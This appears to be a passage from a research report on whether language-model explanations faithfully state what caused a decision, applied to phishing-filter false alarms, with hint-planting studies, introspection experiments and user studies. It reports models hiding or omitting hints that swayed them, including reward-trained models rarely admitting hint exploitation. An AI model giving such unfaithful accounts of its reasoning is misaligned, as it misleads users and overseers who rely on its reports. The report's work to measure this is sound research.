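The choice of emails matters at least as much. Suppose an observer correctly predicts a filter's verdicts on 970 of 1,000 ordinary emails without explanations. If the explanations help her get five more right, the NSG is 5 / 30, or 0.17. If they lead her to get five more wrong, the NSG is −0.17. So a few emails can determine whether the explanations look helpful or harmful. Variants of wrongly flagged emails would give a more stable result, as long as the filter flags some and lets others through.

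A developer doesn't need an observer to investigate a single false alarm, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. Prediction tests are more useful for deciding how far to trust a filter's reasons in general, on behalf of recipients and senders who can't run it themselves.

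## Testing with a known cause, and a test for false positives

Edits and attributions leave some doubt about what caused a flag, and a prediction test doesn't identify the cause. A tester can remove most of this doubt by supplying the cause herself. Suppose she attaches a false scanner report to a genuine email, and the filter's verdict changes from genuine to phishing. She knows why, so she only has to check whether the stated reason mentions the report. The insertion tests described earlier do something similar with random words, but most random words have no effect, so researchers get more cases by using cues they know will sway the model.

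### Hints planted in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained example questions whose correct answer was always the first option, and the models followed the pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' written reasoning never mentioned the features that had swayed them. Like the payroll footer, an answer's position can affect a decision, but few people would give it as a reason.

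Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

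Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning openly relied on the hint. The table shows results for the five hints that were added as text.

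| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Their size explained very little of the difference.

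These rates depend heavily on the hints and the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because the professor can appear in the reasoning without being given as a reason for the answer.

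The low figure for the first hint also calls for some caution. Only about 11% of answers switched to the one that hint suggested, and each version of a question ran once, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. In those cases, the hint had no effect for the model to acknowledge.

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position, is the most like the payroll footer. But it changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison because his methods look for references to added text.

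A separate keyword count is more relevant to email filters. On average, models mentioned the hint in their private reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint in their final text. Either way, someone who reads only that text misses most of the acknowledgements. A filter might likewise mention the footer in its reasoning, then show the recipient a short reason about the link.

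*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. This is plausible if, for example, the professor's opinion leads a model to reconsider the question and find an argument that changes its answer. The reasoning would be incomplete, but the argument would still be a cause of the answer. This defence doesn't work for the payroll reason, because the link barely affected the verdict.

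### Do models still follow hints?

Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become less informative as models improve, which they call the vanishing signal problem. The tests score only cases where a hint misleads the model, and better models should be harder to mislead.

If a model followed hints on 2% of questions (an invented rate), a tester would need 5,000 questions to get 100 cases. Those cases would also be unusual, since most would come from questions where the model was already unsure. We might learn little from its explanations for them about its explanations in general.

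The models that Young tested still switched to the hinted answer between 20.2% and 44.6% of the time, averaged over the six hints. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest, had the highest rate. But his hints were unusually blunt, and the one about the stolen key included an instruction to use the information. Stronger models might ignore these hints.

An email test can avoid much of this problem because the planted cause doesn't have to be a trick. False scanner reports made APOLLO flag nearly every genuine email, and a more capable filter should still give weight to several malware warnings.

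### Preferences trained into the model

A model can find a hint or the payroll footer by rereading its prompt, but whatever makes the footer count against an email is in the model's parameters. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report causes that are in their parameters.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom had to choose between two items of a particular type. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The items differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the item with the higher score:

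score = sum over the five attributes of (weight × scaled value)

They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then used a new set of each model's choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

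| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, without the training | .10 | −.01 |
| The model trained on choices | .54 | .50 |
| The model also trained on correct reports for other characters | .74 | .75 |

The first row serves the same purpose as Nisbett and Wilson's observers. An outsider can't guess random weights from common sense, because a character is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The trained models' reports therefore reflected some information about their own preferences that an outsider would lack. But a correlation of .54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones.

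Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have introspected at all. Learning to make the choices may also have taught them to describe the weights. Singh and colleagues likewise point out that the reports could come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Accurate stored knowledge would be enough to explain a false alarm. A filter that had learned "I count bulk-mail footers against an email" could use that to explain why it flagged the payroll notice.

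But the task was easier than writing a reason for a flag, because Plunkett and colleagues asked about all five attributes and the models never had to choose which one to mention. A filter might correctly report that footers matter when asked about them, yet still cite the link when it explains a verdict.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned to make the choices well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. Even in a 32-billion-parameter model, accurate reports came late. Early in training, its learned weights correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the learned weights. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained on reports.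 A filter could therefore become good at classifying email well before it could accurately report what it was relying on.

The difference seems to depend partly on where the model stores its preferences. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed what training had added to each layer, and found that the later version relied on layers five or six places before those the early version used. They suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it. To test this, they used a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became markedly more accurate.

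The researchers also measured how much the same internal components contributed to choosing and to reporting. In 32 pairs of models, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. A developer might one day use such a measure to judge a filter's reasons without knowing the true cause of each flag. So far, it has separated groups of models in one narrow task, and the researchers selected those groups to be very different.

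### Training models to report what drives them

The last row of the table shows that training on correct reports improves the models' reports. Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The models also got better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not given them. For 100 new characters, the models made choices based on their own ideas of what each character would like, and the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

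*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a similar experiment. Li and colleagues added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Before training, Qwen rarely predicted any change and got both parts of the prediction right 8.9% of the time. After training, it got both right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same data to predict Qwen's behavior.

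This gap is evidence of privileged access, but Qwen could have simulated itself by answering the question without the hint, while Llama had to predict Qwen's mistakes.

It is less clear how far such training generalises. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues took their own training data from a wide range of natural behaviours, and it worked better. Models trained on it became better at predicting the effect of hints, although the training had not targeted hints.

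Even then, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts. Training the models to write free-text explanations worked less well. After this training, Qwen3.5-397B correctly attributed its answer to a hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, but an 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. A company that wants better reasons for false positives might gain as much from asking a stronger model as from training its filter to explain its decisions.

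Training can also produce correct reports for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that a model given ordinary training can learn to describe an internal signal without relying on it. Intervening during training reduced this problem. An email filter could develop a similar fault if every footer in its training examples had caused a flag, because it would learn to give the footer as the reason whenever one was present. The examples should therefore include flagged emails whose footers had no effect.

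Filters change as developers update them, so their explanations have to change too. Somewhat encouragingly, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves described their current behaviour better than the behaviour in their training examples, without being trained on the change.

### Testing the tests

Known causes can also show whether a faithfulness test works. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment with false beliefs covered seven tests, including CC-SHAP. Five apply to reasoning written before the answer. The table shows how often each ranked the faithful explanation higher, across two models and four tasks. Guessing would be right half the time.

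| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 28.6% | 75.2% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 26.6% | 82.4% |
| Add mistakes to the reasoning | 40.5% | 59.9% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| CC-SHAP | 31.8% | 93.9% |

None of the tests was significantly better than guessing in all eight combinations. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, with significant results in five, but it was never right much more than 60% of the time. The models adopted the false beliefs unevenly, which may again explain some of the failures.

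Scores based on changes in probability worked much better than pass-or-fail scores. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with dots in a fact-checking task, the pass-or-fail version scored the faithful explanation higher only 0.8% of the time, again because of ties, while the probability version did so 82.4% of the time. Anyone scoring an email filter's reasons should record how far each edit moves the probability, and should test the scoring method on planted causes before relying on it for natural ones.

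### A proposed test for false positives

The test in this section is this report's own proposal. It combines emails flagged because of a planted cause, where the tester knows why the email was flagged, with natural false positives, which are what developers and recipients care about.

The tester starts with genuine emails that the filter lets through and plants two kinds of cause, a false scanner report and an innocent trigger such as the line "Sent on behalf of the Accounts Office". To make the line affect the verdict, she trains a copy of the filter on a set of emails where the line appears mostly in phishing. She keeps an email only if the filter passes it in at least nine of ten runs without the planted cause and flags it in at least nine of ten runs with the cause. Adding a different harmless line of the same length should not change the verdict.

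She needs both kinds because a scanner report is a good reason to flag an email and the line isn't. If a filter's explanations mention the report but never the line, they may be based on what sounds convincing.

Next, she collects natural false positives by running the original filter on genuine emails whose labels people have checked. She edits features from a fixed list, separately and in combination, to find what caused the errors, and uses attribution to look for causes nobody had suspected. She decides in advance how large an effect must be to count.

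A method from *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for accidental patterns in text classifiers, can help her choose the features. It examines cases where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For footers, she would compare the false positive rates of genuine emails with and without one. Suppose the filter flags 60 of 1,000 genuine emails with footers and 36 of 1,600 without them (invented figures):

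z = (0.060 − 0.0225) / √(0.0369 × 0.9631 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,600)) ≈ 4.9

Here 0.0369 is the overall rate. A value above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, so footers would be worth editing. The comparison alone can't prove that footers cause flags, because emails with footers may also contain more links.

For each false positive, she finds a true positive with a similar score and length. Matching the scores is important because more features can reverse the verdict on a borderline email than on a clear-cut one.

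Three explainers then write a reason for every flag, with the same instructions and word limit. They are the filter itself, an outside model that sees only the email and the verdict, and another that has also studied several thousand of the filter's past verdicts. If the filter saw a scanner report, the outside models must see it too for a fair comparison. The instructions should allow the explainers to name anything in the input, including the scanner report.

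Finally, she scores each reason, using the edits to check whether it names the driver as something that counted against the email, and the prediction test to check whether it helps an observer predict the verdicts on other versions. Scorers, whether people or models, shouldn't know who wrote each reason, and at least two people should check a sample, given how much Young's two methods disagreed.

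### What the results would mean

The table gives invented results for two filters. Each figure is the share of reasons that name the driver.

| | Filter with self-knowledge | Outside model | Filter that guesses | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 85% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Natural false positives | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Planted line | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the filter has self-knowledge, it should do better than both outside models, especially on the planted line, which an outside model would have no particular reason to pick. Its reasons should also lead to better predictions. If it beat only the outside model that hadn't seen its past verdicts, its reasons might contain nothing about itself beyond what an observer could learn from those verdicts.

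A filter that guesses would do no better than the outsiders, even if it named many drivers correctly.

Many of the filter's wrong guesses would be confabulations, and one more control would help to confirm this. The tester removes whatever caused the flag, such as a footer, so that the filter passes the email, then enters "phishing" as the verdict anyway and asks for a reason. If the filter cites the link just as often as it did when the footer caused the flag, its reason would not depend on the actual cause.

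A filter could also be able to identify the driver but leave it out of its reasons. To check for this, the tester asks it directly whether each feature counted against the email, including features that had no effect. If the filter answers correctly but rarely names the driver in its reasons, better instructions might fix the problem. If it can't answer correctly, it would need different training, or the explanation would have to come from another source.

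The results for planted and natural false positives may disagree. A filter might readily report a line it was recently trained to flag, but not a pattern it learned from millions of old emails. In that case, the natural false positives should count for more, because they are the kind the filter will have to explain in use.

### How many emails the test needs

Suppose the outside model names the driver in 40% of false positives and the tester wants to be able to detect a filter that does so in 60%. She accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is:

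n = [1.96 × √(2 × m × (1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6:

n = (1.386 + 0.583)² / 0.04 ≈ 97

At APOLLO's false positive rate of 3.7%, finding 97 false positives takes about 2,600 genuine emails (97 / 0.037). Smaller differences need far more.

| Rates to tell apart | False positives per group | Genuine emails at a 3.7% rate |
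|---|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 42 | 1,100 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 2,600 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 10,500 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,565 | 42,300 |

The last row matters because self-explanations had an advantage of only a few percentage points in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. They used a different measure, but if the advantage in naming drivers is equally small, a test with 97 false positives will probably miss it.

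These numbers are for two separate groups of emails. If both explainers describe the same emails, the tester needs only 97 false positives in total, and possibly fewer. For example, if exactly one explainer is right in only 30% of cases, a paired test needs about 57. Comparing the filter's reasons for false and true positives takes 97 of each, but true positives are easy to collect because the filter flags nearly all phishing emails.

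She will also have to exclude false positives that have no clear driver. If only 70% have one, she needs to start with about 139 false positives, which means roughly 3,750 genuine emails. She should report how many she excluded, because emails with several weak causes may be the hardest to explain. She shouldn't count 16 versions of one email as 16 cases, because they share most of their text.

Some existing experiments produced too few false positives for this comparison. The APOLLO test on 2,000 genuine emails produced about 74, which is somewhat too few. The study that applied CC-SHAP to phishing produced only one across the three models it tested. Even if the model's reason for that false positive had named the driver, the 95% confidence interval for how often its reasons do so would have run from 2.5% to 100%. The GPT-4o classifier that Xue and colleagues tested flagged about 614 genuine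 emails, which is more than enough.

These tests need little computing. Running 16 versions of each of 97 emails ten times takes 15,520 runs, and adding the matched true positives doubles that. If a false scanner report changes nearly every verdict, as it did with APOLLO, about 100 genuine emails will supply the planted cases.

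## What readers do with the reason for a false alarm

The proposed test would measure how often a filter's reasons name what caused a false alarm, but not whether people who read them notice that the alarm is false. Researchers have studied the second question with email users and security analysts, though mostly with reasons made up for the experiment.

### A survey with one false alarm

In their user survey, Desolda and colleagues showed 20 people screenshots of four emails, each with a warning written by APOLLO. Three were phishing, and the fourth was the genuine Facebook email, for which the researchers had forced APOLLO to write a reason. Participants used scales from 1 to 5 to rate their trust in each warning and the risk it described. They also said what they thought they were meant to do in response to the warning.

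| Feature in the warning | Email | Trust | Risk | "Do not continue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link made of numbers | Phishing | 4.25 | 4.2 | 76.2% |
| Misplaced ".com" | Phishing | 4.05 | 4.1 | 76.2% |
| Newly created website | Phishing | 4.25 | 4.2 | 76.2% |
| Link text and destination differ | Genuine | 3.8 | 4.0 | 61.9% |

Desolda and colleagues conclude from the low trust score that the explanation helped people understand that the warning might be wrong. The evidence for this is very weak. They found no significant differences among the four warnings in trust or perceived risk, and did not test the last column. Five people each giving one point less would account for the gap of 0.25 between the two lowest trust scores. The gap in the last column amounts to three people. (The percentages fit 21 responses, one more than the reported number of participants.)

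Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the false alarm involved a different email and a different feature from the other warnings. Nobody saw the Facebook email with another reason or with none. The false warning's average trust score of 3.8 was just below 4, which meant "confident", so people largely trusted it.

### Clicking through a false alarm

Cau and colleagues measured behavior by giving 750 participants an inbox of 14 emails, two of them phishing, and telling them they were testing a new email program. Anyone who clicked the link in a phishing email, or in a genuine Facebook email, saw a warning and could turn back or continue. Language models wrote the warnings for four of the five groups. Two of these groups saw feature-based explanations, which describe a suspicious feature, and two saw counterfactual explanations.

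The table shows how often people continued after seeing a warning. Continuing is the right response to a false alarm but a mistake if the email is phishing.

| Explanation | Phishing emails | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.03% | 14.06% |
| Counterfactual | 12.04% | 10.00% |

Neither difference between the two styles was significant (p = 0.724 for phishing and 0.288 for the false alarm). The false-alarm percentages and the test statistic are consistent with clicks from 27 of 192 people in one group and 19 of 190 in the other, a difference of eight clicks. By the formula in the previous section, the study would have needed to show the false alarm to about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size.

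In their methods section, Cau and colleagues say that a higher click-through rate is better for the false positive, because a low rate means the warning has not helped people recognise the system's mistake. Yet in the abstract they write that counterfactual explanations "diminished false-positive rates", and they later recommend this style where false alarms are a serious risk. By their own criterion, the lower click-through rate is a worse result, since more people turned away from a genuine email. The wording of a warning also can't change the false positive rate, which depends on the classifier.

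Comparing the two columns is a better way to judge whether people could spot the mistake. If they could, they would have continued much more often after the false alarm than after a correct warning. They continued three percentage points more often with feature-based explanations and two points less often with counterfactual ones. In the fifth group, which saw explanations written by experts, the rate was 9.78% for the false alarm and 9.94% for all the warnings.

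There is little sign that any of the explanations helped people tell the false alarm from the real ones, even though four of the five versions of the false warning included Facebook's real web address. That address contained the word "hacked", which may have made people distrust it.

Cau and colleagues didn't include a group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explanations reduced clicks on phishing links from 20.8% to 11.8%. This is a good reason to explain warnings about phishing, but it doesn't show how explanations affect people's responses to false alarms. If explanations make people obey every warning more often, people will also abandon more genuine emails.

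The same problem affects their recommendation to add a prompt or a short delay to prevent impulsive clicks. They base it on the finding that people who reported more mental effort clicked less. But in the groups with feature-based explanations, the odds of continuing past the false alarm were also about half as high for each extra point of effort.

### Security analysts and made-up reasons

Professionals may be harder to mislead. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent for sorting reported emails with 167 security analysts from outside the company, who each judged 25 emails. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a made-up justification that did not obviously conflict with the email. Each analyst's queue included one false positive and one false negative made this way.

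One group saw the agent's verdicts and could open a file with its reasons. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The control group judged the emails without the agent. The table shows how often analysts got the planted cases wrong.

| Planted mistake | With the agent | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine email called malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
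| Malicious email called harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. The results are consistent with that, but each analyst saw only one planted false positive. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the agent's effect of about −13 to +25 percentage points, so the agent could have misled a substantial number of analysts. We also can't tell what the reason contributed, because analysts saw it together with the verdict.

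The analysts were poor at recognising these false alarms with or without the agent. This may be partly because they earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and only one for a genuine email, which gave them a good reason to call a doubtful email malicious. Real security teams have a similar incentive, because missing an attack usually does more harm than blocking a genuine message.

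### Explanations of other wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer itself. In it, 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from an AI system, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The system's answers, half of which were wrong, came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the correct answer.

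| Shown with the system's answer | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, presumably because people could check the answer against them. The figures in the last column are very low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study.

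Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, and 16.7% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three of the twelve explanations, so those three questions may have been easier.

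If the effect is real, it suggests that a faithful reason could help readers notice the mistake about the payroll notice. "This email has a bulk-mail footer" is such a poor reason for the verdict that a reader might question the verdict itself. The stated reason, about the wording and the link, is plausible enough to give a reader no cause for doubt.

### Showing what produced the verdict

The closest test of this idea on emails is in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). The study used a small classifier that first estimates how strongly an email shows each of six features, including time pressure, a warning about a problem and a request for a reply. A formula with fixed weights then turns those estimates into a verdict. The email can affect the verdict only through these features, so a display of them is faithful by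 design, at least in outline.

In the email study, 363 people each judged ten emails. The classifier was wrong about two of them, one false positive and one false negative. On those two emails, people who saw only its verdict were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw which features it had detected were right 68% of the time (p = 0.047).

This result is encouraging, but it was only just statistically significant and combines false positives with false negatives. In a companion study, 342 people identified sparrows from photographs, and showing them the features did not significantly improve their accuracy when the classifier was wrong. Another group in the email study could switch features on or off and see whether the verdict changed. They changed wrongly detected features more often than correct ones (22% against 9%), but their final answers were no more accurate when they made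 changes.

The display also shows only part of the cause. If a bulk-mail footer made the classifier detect time pressure, a reader would see "time pressure" but not the footer. She might notice the mistake in a calm email, but the payroll notice does have urgent wording, so nothing would look wrong.

Bogani and colleagues compared showing people a faithful display with showing them no explanation, so the benefit might have come from having any list of features to check. None of these studies compared faithful and unfaithful reasons for the same false alarms. A researcher could make that comparison by showing one group the footer reason for the payroll notice and another group the reason about the link.

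Such a study should also include real phishing emails, because a faithful reason can weaken a correct warning. If the filter flagged a phishing email because of its footer, the faithful reason would sound as unconvincing as it does for a false alarm, and the recipient might click the link.

### What the wrong repair costs

The stated reason can also mislead people who already know the payroll notice is genuine and want to stop the filter from flagging it.

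The payroll provider first changes the wording and the link, then removes the bank request, but the filter still flags the notice, as the earlier edits showed it would. The provider has now changed everything that looks suspicious and has no reason to suspect the footer.

Meanwhile, the university's security analyst reads the same reason and sets the filter to ignore mismatched links. With the same invented figures, that change alone would barely lower the payroll notice's score, and the filter would still hold it. The change would also weaken the filter against phishing, because it applies to every email the university receives. If a mismatched link adds as much to a phishing email's raw score as to the notice's, a phishing email that had a probability of 0.55 would now get 0.49 and reach the inbox.

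Repeated false alarms may also make staff less careful. In the study by Cau and colleagues, people in the counterfactual groups who found the warnings more familiar were more likely to click through to phishing sites. The odds rose about 2.3 times for each point on a five-point familiarity scale. This is only a correlation, but it fits other research in which people paid less attention to warnings they had seen repeatedly.

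With a faithful reason, the provider's first repair could have been to remove the footer, and the next notice would have got through with its original wording and link. The analyst would have left the link rule alone and reported the problem to the filter's developer, who could have looked for other emails affected by the same fault. In the previous section's invented comparison of emails with and without footers, fixing that fault would prevent about 38 of the 96 false alarms, if the footers caused the whole difference in rates.

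The recipient could spot the mistake at once from the footer reason, because it was weak. If the link had caused the flag, a faithful reason would have sounded as convincing as the unfaithful one, and she probably wouldn't have spotted the mistake. But the provider would have fixed the link, and the next notice would have got through.
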